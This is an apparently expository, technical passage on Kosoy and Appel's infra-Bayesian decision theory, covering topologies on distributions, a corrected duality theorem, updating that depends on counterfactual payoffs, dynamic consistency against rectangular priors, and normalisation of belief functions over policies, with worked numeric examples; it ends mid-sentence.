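The point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge in the weak topology to the point mass at 1. Their total variation distance from it is always 1, the largest possible, because the event that the state is exactly 1 has probability 0 under each of them and 1 under the limit.

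The difference between total variation and the weak topology matters for a learner with a long horizon. Compare weather that is rainy every day with weather that is rainy for $n$ days and dry ever after. The total variation distance between them is 1 for every $n$. But if each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, their total payoffs can differ by at most a fraction $0.9^n$ of the payoff scale, or about 0.005 for $n = 50$. In the weak topology, the second kind of weather converges to the first as $n$ grows, so a hypothesis can be close to the truth if it is accurate for a very long time, even if it eventually fails. Total variation requires near agreement over the whole future, which is hard to justify when no hypothesis describes the environment exactly.

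The probability distributions on a compact metric space also form a compact set in the weak topology, and all of them are countably additive. *Expected Utility with Multiple Priors* describes a similar contrast in an economic model, where acts with finitely many outcomes lead to finitely additive probabilities and continuous acts lead to countably additive ones.

In exchange, Kosoy and Appel's theory can assign values only to continuous payoff functions. In the earlier example of the day of the next rain, adding a state "never" as the limit of the days makes the space compact. The point masses on the days then converge to the point mass on "never". A bet that it will eventually rain pays 1 on every day and 0 at "never". Its expected payoff is 1 under each day's point mass but 0 under their limit, so closing the set of these point masses would change the bet's value from 1 to 0. The theory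 assigns the bet no value because its payoff is discontinuous at "never".

A bet that it rains within $n$ days is continuous, and it is worth 0 for every $n$ when the set contains all the point masses. These bets all pay 0 at "never", so they no longer approach a sure payoff of 1 as $n$ grows, and the jump in value from 0 to 1 that appeared on the integers disappears. Kosoy and Appel could have allowed discontinuous payoffs by using finitely additive measures, as Gilboa and Schmeidler do. Appel thought this was probably feasible but expected subtle technical problems.

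### Spaces that are not compact

Many spaces have no natural "never" to add. Kosoy and Appel extended their theory to Polish spaces, which include the integers and the real line. A Polish space has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a metric under which a sequence converges whenever its later terms get arbitrarily close to one another. On such a space, a sequence of probability distributions can fail to converge because its mass keeps moving farther out, as it does for the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on.

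Appel later found that this extension contained a mistake. The duality theorem had claimed that suitable functionals correspond to sets of a-measures, but the long-run lowest payoff is a counterexample. For a payoff function $f$ on the integers, let

$$\psi(f) = \liminf_{n \to \infty} f(n),$$

the limit, as $n$ grows, of the lowest payoff beyond $n$. It is concave, monotone and Lipschitz with constant 1, and it preserves every constant. Now let $f_n$ pay 0 on the first $n$ integers and 1 on all later ones, so that $\psi(f_n) = 1$ for every $n$. If a set of a-measures represented $\psi$, each pair $(m, b)$ in it would have to satisfy $m(f_n) + b \geq 1$. But $m$ is countably additive, so $m(f_n)$ shrinks to 0 and $b$ must be at least 1. The set would then value a sure 0 at 1 or more, although $\psi(0) = 0$. Normalisation fails here as it did for the one-state functional with a jump.

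The original proof wrongly measured closeness between payoff functions by their largest difference in any state. By that measure, $f_n$ stays at distance 1 from the constant 0. Appel replaced this measure with strict convergence, which requires that the functions share a common bound and that their largest difference from the limit shrinks to 0 on every compact set of states. This is the convergence needed for $\mu_n(f_n)$ to approach $\mu(f)$ whenever $\mu_n$ converges weakly to $\mu$. The functions $f_n$ converge strictly to 0, because a compact set of integers is finite and $f_n$ is eventually 0 on all of it. On a compact space, strict convergence is the same as the largest difference shrinking to 0, so the counterexample does not affect the duality theorem there.

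The corrected theorem concerns functionals that are concave, monotone and Lipschitz with constant 1 and value 0 at 0 or more. A set of a-measures represents such a functional exactly when it is continuous from above: if payoff functions decrease to a continuous limit, their values must decrease to the value of that limit. Continuity from below is the matching requirement for increasing payoff functions, and it keeps the set close to compact. Three rules for the day of the next rain, now without the state "never", show how these conditions differ:

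| Rule | Bet on rain only after day $n$ | Bet on rain by day $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run lowest payoff | 1 for every $n$ | 0 for every $n$ |
| Lowest payoff on any day | 0 for every $n$ | 0 for every $n$ |
| Daily chance from 0.2 to 0.6 | $0.4^n$ | $1 - 0.8^n$ |

Continuity from above requires the middle column to fall to 0, and continuity from below requires the last column to rise to 1. The long-run rule fails both tests. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem still represents it with the set of all finitely additive probabilities that give every finite set of days probability 0. The lowest-payoff rule is represented by countably additive distributions, the point masses, but the set of them is too large to be compact. Monotone continuity excludes both rules and allows the third.

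Together, continuity from above and continuity from below are equivalent to continuity under the strict topology, which Appel made part of the definition of an inframeasure. If payoffs may be any bounded numbers, this is also equivalent to requiring that, for every tolerance and every bound on payoffs, some compact set of states determines values to within that tolerance. In the third row of the table, the first 21 days determine the value of any option with payoffs between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, since $0.8^{21}$ is about 0.009. Kosoy and Appel had earlier required a single compact set to work for every bound on payoffs, which turned out to be stricter than necessary.

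The new definition also requires a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so no minimal point can have $\lambda$ above 1. This excludes the square root and the capped doubling rule.

Appel also corrected the distance between hypotheses. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Kosoy and Appel had used the largest difference between two hypotheses' values for any payoff function, which has the same defect as total variation. Their next version divided each difference by the largest of 1, the payoff function's steepness (its Lipschitz constant) and its largest absolute payoff. The point masses at 0.99 and 1 are then at most 0.01 apart.

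A cap on gains shows that dividing by size was not enough. Let $\psi_n(f) = \min(\mu(f), n)$, which follows an ordinary distribution $\mu$ but never assigns a value above $n$. For any option, $\psi_n$ agrees with $\mu$ once $n$ is large enough. But a sure payoff of $c$ above $n$ produces a difference of $c - n$, and dividing by $c$ gives a ratio that approaches 1 as $c$ grows. The distance between $\psi_n$ and $\mu$ is therefore 1 for every $n$. Appel corrects this by dividing by the square of the size. The ratio is then largest at $c = 2n$, where it equals $1/(4n)$, so the capped hypotheses converge to $\mu$. For hypotheses with finite values, Appel proves that convergence in the corrected distance is equivalent to $\psi_n(f_n)$ approaching $\psi(f)$ whenever $f_n$ converges strictly to $f$.

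## Restoring the scale after new evidence

When an agent learns that some states are impossible, its infradistribution restricted to the remaining states usually no longer gives constant payoffs of 0 and 1 the expected values 0 and 1. In the simpler case of ordinary conditioning, if the remaining states had a total probability of 0.4, a payoff of 1 on all of them adds only 0.4 to the expectation, and dividing by 0.4 restores the scale. Kosoy and Appel's update also ends with a rescaling, but the agent must first specify what it would have received in the states it has ruled out, because which distribution is worst for it depends on the payoffs in every state.

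### Restricting and rescaling

Let $Z$ be the observed event and let $g$ give the payoffs outside it. Write $f_Z g$ for the payoff function that equals $f$ on $Z$ and $g$ elsewhere. The first step values each $f$ at $h(f_Z g)$, where $h$ is the functional before the observation. The second step applies the rescaling map for inframeasures, so that payoffs of 0 and 1 throughout $Z$ again have values 0 and 1:

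$$(h|_g Z)(f) = \frac{h(f_Z g) - h(0_Z g)}{h(1_Z g) - h(0_Z g)}.$$

In terms of a-measures, the first step restricts each measure to $Z$ and adds the expected payoff from $g$ outside $Z$ to the guaranteed payoff $b$. The second step shifts and rescales the resulting pairs.

If $h$ is an ordinary expectation, $g$ adds the same amount to all four terms and cancels, leaving Bayes' rule. With several distributions, $g$ adds more under some than under others, so it can change which one is worst.

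Suppose the states are $z_1$, $z_2$ and $w$, the priors are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and the agent learns that the state is not $w$. The table gives values before and after rescaling for two choices of $g$. The last column gives the lower expectation after updating each prior by Bayes' rule.

| Payoff on $z_1$ and $z_2$ | $g=0$, before | $g=0$, after | $g=1$, before | $g=1$, after | Each prior separately |
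|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on $z_1$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Bet on $z_2$ | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Sure 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second prior is worse for a bet on $z_1$. When $g = 1$, however, the agent also gets 0.6 from $w$ under this prior, compared with 0.4 under the first, so the adversary gives up 0.2 by using it. This makes the bet on $z_1$ more valuable. The adversary gives up nothing extra when it uses the first prior against a bet on $z_2$.

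The two priors form a crisp infradistribution, but the updated set is no longer crisp. With $g = 0$, the updated pairs have weights $\lambda$ of 1.5 and 1. With $g = 1$, the weights are 1 and 0.67, and the second pair has a guaranteed payoff of 0.33. Sure payoffs keep their values in both cases. In general, the update restores endpoint normalisation but does not always preserve constants. If $g = 0.5$, a sure 0.5 on $Z$ pays 0.5 in all three states, so its value before rescaling is 0.5. Payoffs of 0 and 1 on $Z$ have values 0.2 and 0.7 before rescaling, so the sure 0.5 is worth $(0.5 - 0.2)/(0.7 - 0.2) = 0.6$ afterwards.

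### The gap as a probability

The denominator is the gap between the best and the worst value the agent can still have, given $g$:

$$P_g(Z) = h(1_Z g) - h(0_Z g).$$

The gap is the amount by which the agent's value rises when the payoff on $Z$ goes from 0 to 1 and payoffs elsewhere stay fixed. For an ordinary distribution, this gap is the probability of $Z$. For a set of priors, it lies between the lowest and highest probabilities of $Z$. When the payoff on $Z$ is 1, the adversary uses some prior. If that payoff drops to 0, the agent's value under this prior falls by the probability the prior gives $Z$, and another prior may lower the value further. The gap is therefore at least this probability. Similarly, the gap is at most the probability of $Z$ under the prior that the adversary uses when the payoff on $Z$ is 0.

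In the example, the gap is 0.4 when $g = 0$, which is the lowest probability of $Z$, and 0.6 when $g = 1$, which is the highest. Gaps are not additive. $Z$ and $w$ each have a gap of 0.4 with $g = 0$ and 0.6 with $g = 1$. Kosoy and Appel therefore suggest reading the gap as a measure of how much the agent has at stake in the event. The gap reduces to a probability when there is only one distribution.

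A small gap makes the updated values more sensitive to payoffs, because the update divides by the gap. If one prior gives $Z$ probability 0.9 and another gives it 0.01, the update with $g = 0$ turns the first prior into a pair with $\lambda = 0.9/0.01 = 90$. A small change in payoffs can then change a value by 90 times as much. The updated functional is still Lipschitz, and Kosoy and Appel show that updating preserves this property whenever the gap is positive.

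The agent also cannot update on every event, because the theory assigns values only to continuous payoff functions and the combined function $f_Z g$ may jump at the boundary of $Z$. There is no jump if both $Z$ and its complement are closed, as they are when $Z$ is the event that a history begins with a particular finite sequence of actions and observations. For other observations, Kosoy and Appel use a continuous likelihood $L$, which gives the probability of the observation in each state, and replace $f_Z g$ with $Lf + (1-L)g$. Suppose an unreliable witness reports "not $w$" whenever this is true and half the time when it is false. With $g = 0$, the gap is then 0.7 and a bet on $z_1$ is worth $0.1/0.7 \approx 0.14$. This is less than 0.25 because $w$ is still possible after the report.

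### Keeping to an earlier plan

Updating each prior separately maintains constant preservation, because every updated prior is a probability distribution. But it can make an agent reverse its plan. Suppose two options both pay 0 if $w$ is true, while the first pays 0.9 on $z_1$ and the second pays 1 on $z_2$. Beforehand, they are worth 0.09 and 0.1, so the agent plans to choose the second. After the agent rules out $w$ and updates each prior, they are worth 0.225 and 0.167, so it prefers the first.

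The reversal happens because the adversary chooses again after the observation. Beforehand, the second option's worst prior is the one that gives $z_2$ probability 0.1. This prior also gave $Z$ the higher probability, 0.6, and conditioning on $Z$ removes that advantage. The inframeasure update avoids the problem by keeping the original weights. Rearranging its definition gives

$$h(f_Z g) = h(0_Z g) + P_g(Z)\,(h|_g Z)(f).$$

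If the gap is positive, the agent ranks payoffs on $Z$ after the observation just as it ranked the corresponding complete options before, a property called dynamic consistency. With $g = 0$, the two options in the example are worth 0.225 and 0.25 after the update, so the agent keeps to its plan. Dynamic consistency is guaranteed only if $g$ is what the agent would have received. With $g = 1$, the agent in the example would switch to the first option.

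Updating on one event and then on another, with the same $g$, gives the same result as a single update on their intersection.

Ghirardato and colleagues show how much consistency remains when the agent updates each prior. They call one act unambiguously better than another if the agent still prefers it after both are mixed with any third act, which amounts to a higher expected payoff under every prior. This ranking is incomplete, and it is dynamically consistent exactly when the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule. It does not rank the two options above, because the first prior favours one and the second favours the other. An agent using the maxmin rule must still choose between them, and that choice can change after updating.

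Payoffs in states that did not occur can matter to an agent's choice, though this may seem odd. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and the agent sees the result and names a side without knowing which of two payment rules applies. Under rule A, naming the side that came up pays 1 and naming the other pays 0. Under rule B, if the coin lands heads, naming tails pays 1 and naming heads pays 0.1. If it lands tails, naming tails pays 0.5 and naming heads pays 0. A plan of always naming tails has an expected payoff of 0.5 under rule A and 0.75 under rule B, so its worst-case value is 0.5. A plan of naming the side that came up has an expected payoff of 1 under rule A and 0.3 under rule B, so its worst-case value is 0.3.

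Now the coin lands heads. The inframeasure update still favours naming tails, by 0.5 to 0.1, even though naming heads guarantees 0.1 and naming tails could pay nothing. This is because $g$ includes what the agent would have received had the coin landed tails, which is 1 under rule A and 0.5 under rule B. Naming tails now pays less under rule A, but the agent would have received more under that rule after the other result.

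Kosoy and Appel answer that the same question arises for Bayes' rule, since one could also ask why present beliefs should agree with an earlier prior. They think consistency matters when an agent can commit its later self to a plan, and when a learner's guarantees concern its expected payoff as judged at the start. They accept that an agent may have reason to trust its later reasoning more, for example after running a computation whose result it could not predict. Consistency does have a drawback in the coin case, because an agent that forgets $g$, or never knew it, cannot carry out the update.

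### Rectangular sets of priors

Economists have often preferred to treat payoffs in ruled-out states as irrelevant, a principle they call consequentialism. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) take both this principle and dynamic consistency as axioms, then ask which sets of priors satisfy both.

The answer depends on the order in which information arrives. Suppose the agent first learns whether $F$ or its complement $F'$ is true, and later learns the exact state. A set of priors is rectangular if it contains every distribution of the form

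$$m(F)\,p(\cdot \mid F) + m(F')\,p'(\cdot \mid F'),$$

where $m$, $p$ and $p'$ may be three different members of the set. The adversary can therefore take the probability of $F$ from one prior and the probabilities within $F$ from another. With more stages, the same condition applies at each of them. Epstein and Schneider prove that if preferences satisfy the Gilboa–Schmeidler axioms after every history, together with some simpler conditions, they are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

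Rectangularity works because the agent can calculate backwards. At the last stage, the agent finds the lowest expected payoff after each possible observation. It then treats these values as payoffs at the stage before. The adversary's later choices no longer depend on its earlier ones, so it gains nothing by choosing again after an observation.

If the set is not rectangular, the theorist can replace it with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the example with $z_1$, $z_2$ and $w$, the probability of $Z$ ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and the probability of $z_2$ given $Z$ ranges from 1/6 to 3/4. The larger set lets these two probabilities vary separately, so the lowest probability of $z_2$ falls from 0.1 to 0.067. The option that pays 1 on $z_2$ is then worth less, from the start, than the option that pays 0.9 on $z_1$. The agent no longer changes its plan after learning $Z$, but only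 because the larger set led it to choose a different plan at the start.

Epstein and Schneider illustrate how new evidence can reverse an agent's preference with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or green. The agent's priors put the chance of blue between 1/6 and 1/2. At first, it prefers a bet on "blue or green", worth 2/3, to a bet on "red or green", worth 1/2. It then learns whether the drawn ball is green. If it is, both bets win. If not, updating each prior makes a bet on red worth 0.4 and a bet on blue worth 1/3, so the agent now prefers the bet on "red or green".

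| Method | "Red or green" at the start | "Blue or green" at the start | Same bet once green is ruled out: red | Same bet once green is ruled out: blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, each prior updated | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Smallest rectangular set | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.4 | 0.333 |
| Inframeasure update, $g=1$ | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The rectangular set reverses the initial ranking, which is the one people usually give for the urn. It also lets the chance of red range from 0.2 to about 0.56, even though the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The original set would not have needed enlarging if the agent had first learned whether the ball was red, because it is already rectangular for that order of information. The inframeasure update keeps both the original set and the initial ranking, but it makes the later choice depend on what the bets would have paid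 on green.

Epstein and Schneider conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in cases like the urn but natural in many others. In one of their examples, a random walk, the agent knows only an interval for the chance of a step up, and the interval applies afresh at each step. A rectangular set describes this directly. The two-day weather bet has the same structure when the second day's chance of rain may depend on the first day's weather. When both days share one unknown chance of rain, the set is not rectangular, and making it rectangular lowers the value of the copying policy from 0.46 to 0.34.

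Epstein and Schneider also distinguish the models an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences, because that set may contain distributions added only for consistency. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the same enlargement as adding experts to an initial group until their opinions form a rectangular set. They derive it from two coherence axioms and present it as a way to combine opinions without sure regret. This is a reason to accept the larger set, but, as in the urn example, some of the added experts may contradict known facts.

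The conflict also arises in models other than maxmin. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that a condition similar to rectangularity determines when dynamic consistency and consequentialism can hold together for agents who average over priors in a way that penalises variation between them. In Epstein and Schneider's account, Hansen and Sargent's robust control model starts with a hypothesis set that is defined by a limit on relative entropy and is not rectangular. To update the set, the theorist fixes a plan, finds the worst distribution for that plan, and uses that distribution's remaining relative entropy as the new limit. Like the inframeasure update, this makes later values depend on more than the payoffs that are still possible.

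### When nothing is at stake

The inframeasure update fails if $P_g(Z) = 0$, because it would divide by zero. The agent's payoffs on $Z$ then cannot affect its worst-case value. With an ordinary distribution, this happens only when $Z$ had probability 0, but with a set of priors, a single prior that gives $Z$ probability 0 can be enough.

If we add the prior (0, 0, 1) to the first example and set $g = 0$, the adversary can always choose this prior and hold the agent to 0, so the gap is 0 and the update fails. If we set $g = 1$, the new prior gives the agent 1 whatever happens on $Z$, so it is never worse for the agent than the other priors, and the update gives the same values as before.

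Now suppose the added prior is (0, 0.01, 0.99), which gives $Z$ a small positive probability. Prior-by-prior updating turns this prior into certainty of $z_2$, so a bet on $z_1$ is worth 0, and it stays at 0 however small the positive probability becomes. At exactly 0, Bayes' rule does not apply to the prior. Ghirardato and colleagues' version of the method drops such priors, so the bet's value jumps back to 0.25. With $g = 1$, the inframeasure update values the bet at 0.5 throughout. With $g = 0$, it values the bet at 0 for every positive probability and fails at exactly 0. Epstein and Schneider exclude the zero-probability case by assuming that every prior gives each possible event a positive probability.

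Outside the crisp case, the gap can be 0 even if $Z$ is quite likely. For example, suppose $h$ is the capped doubling rule $h(f) = \min(2\mu(f), 1)$, with $\mu(Z) = 0.3$ and $g = 1$. The payoffs outside $Z$ already bring the value to the cap, so no payoff on $Z$ can raise it. If $g = 0$ instead, the gap is 0.6 and the update works.

### Updating a mixture of hypotheses

An agent with several hypotheses $h_i$ and prior weights $\zeta_i$ values an option at $\sum_i \zeta_i h_i(f)$. To update this mixture, it can update each hypothesis and then change the weights. Applying the rearranged formula to each $h_i$ gives

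$$\sum_i \zeta_i \bigl(h_i(f_Z g) - h_i(0_Z g)\bigr) = \sum_i \zeta_i P_{g,i}(Z)\,(h_i|_g Z)(f),$$

where $P_{g,i}(Z)$ is the gap for hypothesis $i$. Setting $f = 1$ gives the gap for the whole mixture, and dividing by it gives the updated value:

$$\frac{\sum_i \zeta_i P_{g,i}(Z)\,(h_i|_g Z)(f)}{\sum_i \zeta_i P_{g,i}(Z)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with gaps in place of the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the observation.

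Suppose one hypothesis is the original pair of priors and the other is the single distribution (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), each with weight one half. If $g = 0$ and the agent learns that $w$ is false, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.2, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. A bet on $z_1$ is then worth $\tfrac23 \times 0.25 + \tfrac13 \times 0.5$, or about 0.33. If $g = 1$, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.2, the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the bet is worth 0.5. The payoffs outside $Z$ therefore affect both how far the weights shift and how much a bet is worth under each hypothesis.

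A hypothesis with a gap of 0 receives weight 0 and drops out. Updating it alone fails, but updating the mixture succeeds as long as some hypothesis with positive prior weight has a positive gap. Dropping it doesn't affect choice, because it added the same amount to the value of every option on $Z$. Kosoy and Appel regard this as protection against despair, because a hypothesis under which the agent is doomed whatever it does cannot influence its choices. Neither can a hypothesis under which everything will turn out perfectly whatever the agent does.

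The protection weakens gradually when a hypothesis leaves a little at stake. Suppose an agent gives some weight to a hypothesis on which a meteor will soon kill it, and it can still affect only whether it says goodbye to its family. The gap is small, so the hypothesis has little influence on decisions where much else is at stake, but it may still justify a phone call. If the agent instead put the meteor and ordinary life into a single hypothesis set, with no weights between them, the adversary could always choose the meteor, and the agent might spend all its time on goodbyes.

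## One scale for all policies

Endpoint normalisation, as described so far, applies to a single set of a-measures. An agent that acts repeatedly needs a set for each policy, because its policy affects which histories can occur. Scaling each set separately can change which policy looks best, so Kosoy and Appel put all the sets on one scale.

### Belief functions

A belief function $\Theta$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a set $\Theta(\pi)$ of a-measures over the histories that $\pi$ can produce. The value of the policy for a payoff function $f$ is

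$$E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f) = \inf_{(m,b) \in \Theta(\pi)} \left( m(f) + b \right),$$

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. In the two-day weather example with one unknown chance of rain, the copying policy's set contains one distribution over two-day histories for each chance of rain from 0.2 to 0.6.

An ordinary environment also gives each policy a distribution over histories, but it responds only to actions the agent has taken. A belief function can cover problems in which someone predicts what the agent would do. Suppose a lender always correctly predicts whether the agent would repay a loan. The lender always grants the loan to an agent who would repay, and grants it with probability 0.2 to one who would default. The agent's payoff is 0.5 if it gets the loan and repays, 0.9 if it gets the loan and defaults, and 0 if it gets no loan. The repaying policy is worth 0.5 and the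 defaulting policy is worth $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$.

Kosoy and Appel also define $\Theta$ for partial policies, which specify the agent's actions after only some histories. To build a partial policy's set, we take the sets of all the full policies that extend it, cut their histories off where the partial policy's instructions end, and add mixtures and limits. Cutting histories short changes neither the weight $\lambda$ nor the guaranteed payoff $b$, so a partial policy is worth as much as its worst completion.

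A belief function counts as a hypothesis if it meets nine conditions. Several of them ask of each $\Theta(\pi)$ what the definition of an inframeasure asks of a single set, with one bound on $\lambda$ and $b$ that holds for all policies. Another, Hausdorff continuity, limits how much the sets can change when the policy changes only at a late time. The normalisation condition is

$$\min_\pi E_{\Theta(\pi)}(0) = 0, \qquad \max_\pi E_{\Theta(\pi)}(1) = 1.$$

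This keeps every policy's value between 0 and 1 when payoffs lie in that range, since monotonicity gives

$$0 \leq E_{\Theta(\pi)}(0) \leq E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f) \leq E_{\Theta(\pi)}(1) \leq 1.$$

The second range result therefore holds for each policy, even if that policy gives the constants 0 and 1 other values.

### Why not scale each policy's set separately?

Suppose the agent learns that it has the loan, and we keep only the histories in which this happens. The defaulting policy's set now has weight 0.2 and the repaying policy's set has weight 1, so a sure payoff of 1 on the remaining histories is worth 0.2 under the defaulting policy and 1 under the repaying policy. The family therefore already satisfies the collective condition. Repaying is still worth 0.5 and defaulting 0.18.

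If we scaled the defaulting policy's set separately, we would divide its values by 0.2. Defaulting would then be worth 0.9, and the agent would prefer it to repaying. But an agent with that policy gets the loan only a fifth of the time. The weight of 0.2 accounts for this, so dividing by it would leave the lower chance of a loan out of the comparison. Kosoy and Appel reject separate scaling because it breaks dynamic consistency. An agent that planned to repay would default once it had the money.

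Separate scaling can also be impossible. If the lender never lends to someone who would default, the defaulting policy's set has weight 0 after the agent gets the loan, so scaling it would require dividing by zero. On the shared scale, defaulting is worth 0.

The problem does not arise for a set of ordinary environments, without the imaginary rewards that Kosoy and Appel add to handle predictors. Let the hypothesis be a set of pairs $(\lambda e, b)$, where $e$ is an environment. Running any policy in $e$ gives a distribution of weight $\lambda$, so under every policy a sure 0 is worth the infimum of $b$ and a sure 1 is worth the infimum of $\lambda + b$. The factor that normalises one policy's set therefore normalises all of them. Policies need different factors only if the sets depend on the policy in some other way, as they do when a lender predicts the policy.

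### Normalising a raw family

Kosoy and Appel show that a family of sets of a-measures, one set for each full policy, can become a hypothesis if it meets four conditions. Every set must be non-empty, the sets must vary continuously with the policy, and it must be possible to set a common scale. There must also be a shared bound on $\lambda$ and $b$ such that every point either obeys the bound or is the sum of an sa-measure and a point that obeys it.

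The theorist then adds mixtures, limits and the upper completion to each set, none of which changes a value, and normalises the family. Let $\beta$ be the lowest value that any policy gives a sure 0, and $M$ the highest value that any policy gives a sure 1. The map on pairs is the same for every policy:

$$(m,b) \mapsto \frac{1}{M-\beta}\,(m,\; b-\beta).$$

The finished hypothesis therefore has the values

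$$E_{\Theta(\pi)}(f) = \alpha\left(E_{\text{raw}(\pi)}(f) - \beta\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{M-\beta}.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ do not depend on the policy or the payoff function. Since $\alpha$ is positive, the ranking of the policies under each payoff function does not change.

For example, let policy A have the single pair $(0.3\mu, 0.1)$ and policy B the single pair $(0.4\nu, 0.2)$, and let $f$ have an expected payoff of 0.9 under $\mu$ and 0.3 under $\nu$. Then $\beta = 0.1$, $M = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 2$.

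| Payoff | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $f$ | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Sure 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

After this, neither policy's set is an infradistribution, because a sure 1 has value 0.6 under policy A and a sure 0 has value 0.2 under policy B. Only the family as a whole reaches both 0 and 1.

Many decision problems need no scaling at first. Kosoy and Appel consider a set of environments that may respond to the agent's whole policy, as the lender does. Each environment gives each policy an ordinary probability distribution, so under every policy a certain payoff of 0 has value 0 and a certain payoff of 1 has value 1. Then $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so a policy's value is its lowest expected payoff over the set.

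### When there is no scale to set

Normalisation fails if $M = \beta$. In that case, every policy satisfies

$$E_{\Theta(\pi)}(1) \leq M = \beta \leq E_{\Theta(\pi)}(0) \leq E_{\Theta(\pi)}(1),$$

so all these values are equal. By the earlier result for single sets, each policy's set then has only the minimal point $(0,b)$, with the same $b$ for all policies. The agent gets $b$ whatever it does and whatever its payoff function.

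Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis nontrivial if, under at least one policy, a sure payoff of 0 and a sure payoff of 1 have different values. This condition guarantees that $M$ is greater than $\beta$, but it is stronger than normalisation needs. Suppose the only minimal point is $(0, 0.2)$ under policy A and $(0, 0.6)$ under policy B. Payoffs make no difference under either policy, so the family is trivial. Yet $M - \beta$ is 0.4, so normalisation is still possible. It gives A the value 0 and B the value 1 for every payoff function, so the agent always prefers B.

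### Mixtures fall short of the full scale

An agent with hypotheses $\Theta_i$ and prior weights $\zeta_i$ mixes their sets policy by policy, so policy $\pi$ is worth $\sum_i \zeta_i E_{\Theta_i(\pi)}(f)$. For infinitely many hypotheses, Kosoy and Appel again require the prior-weighted average of their bounds on $\lambda$ to be finite. One nontrivial hypothesis with positive prior weight is enough to give the mixture a scale, because no other hypothesis can cancel the difference it creates between the values of a sure 0 and a sure 1.

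A mixture of normalised infradistributions is itself normalised, but a mixture of normalised belief functions may not be. Suppose the values of a sure 0 are all 0, and two hypotheses give a sure 1 these values:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 1 | 0.2 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each hypothesis reaches 1 under a different policy, and the agent can follow only one policy. In general, the mixture's highest value is at most the average of the hypotheses' highest values, and its lowest value is at least the average of their lowest values. The mixture therefore stays between 0 and 1 but may cover only part of that range.

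Kosoy and Appel consider this a mild defect of the condition, since the agent can rescale after mixing. Here the agent would divide every value by 0.6, which doesn't change its choice.

Rescaling does affect choice if the agent then mixes the result with a third hypothesis. Suppose the mixture above values policy A at 0.30 and policy B at 0.20 for the agent's payoff function, while the third hypothesis values them at 0.40 and 0.52. An even mixture without rescaling gives 0.35 for A and 0.36 for B. If the agent first divides the earlier mixture's values by 0.6, they become 0.50 and 0.33, and the even mixture gives 0.45 for A and about 0.43 for B, which reverses the ranking. Rescaling the mixture of the first two hypotheses has raised their combined share of the influence from a half to five eighths, although the prior weights are unchanged.

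### What a prior weight means

The order of scaling and mixing matters even with two hypotheses. Suppose hypothesis 1 has weight 0.2 under both policies, and its distributions give expected payoffs of 1 for policy A and 0 for policy B. Hypothesis 2 has weight 1 under both, with expected payoffs of 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B.

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, mixed without scaling | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
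| B, mixed without scaling | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| A, scaled first | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B, scaled first | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The agent chooses policy B if it mixes the raw hypotheses and policy A if it scales them first. Scaling multiplies the influence of hypothesis 1 by five. An even mixture of the raw hypotheses equals, up to a common factor, a mixture of the scaled ones with prior weights of 1/6 on hypothesis 1 and 5/6 on hypothesis 2. Policy A is better whenever the scaled version of hypothesis 1 has a prior weight above 3/13, or about 0.23.

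The right order depends on where the 0.2 came from. If hypothesis 1 gave the agent's observations so far a probability of 0.2 and hypothesis 2 gave them a probability of 1, Bayes' rule turns equal prior weights into 1/6 and 5/6. Mixing the raw hypotheses has the same effect, while scaling them first would discard the evidence. If the 0.2 only reflects how the theorist wrote the hypothesis down, it should not count against hypothesis 1, and the theorist should scale first. A prior weight of one half therefore has a definite meaning only for hypotheses on a common scale. After receiving evidence, the agent has to rescale all its hypotheses by the same factor or transfer the lost weight to the prior.

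In a later treatment of belief functions, Kosoy and Appel depart from their usual method and update without rescaling. The prior stays fixed, and a hypothesis that predicted the observations badly has less weight left in its a-measures. They sometimes update one hypothesis on several overlapping observations and then recombine the results. If each part had its own scale factor, recombining them would not recover the original hypothesis. Without rescaling, the numbers shrink with every observation, but the agent can rescale everything together at the end.

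Using a common scale also allows a policy that is worth nothing under either hypothesis to change the choice between two others. Suppose the agent has a third policy, C, which has weight 1 under both hypotheses but always pays 0. A sure 1 is now worth 1 under hypothesis 1 if the agent follows C, so hypothesis 1 already satisfies the collective condition and needs no scaling. The even mixture then ranks B above A, whereas without C the agent would scale hypothesis 1 and choose A. The theorist can avoid this by choosing different prior weights when C becomes available, but then those weights depend on the list of policies as well as on how plausible the hypotheses are.

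### Highest or lowest value of a sure 1

Kosoy and Appel chose the original condition so that the worst case would be worth 0 and the best case 1. Appel later replaced the maximum with a minimum:

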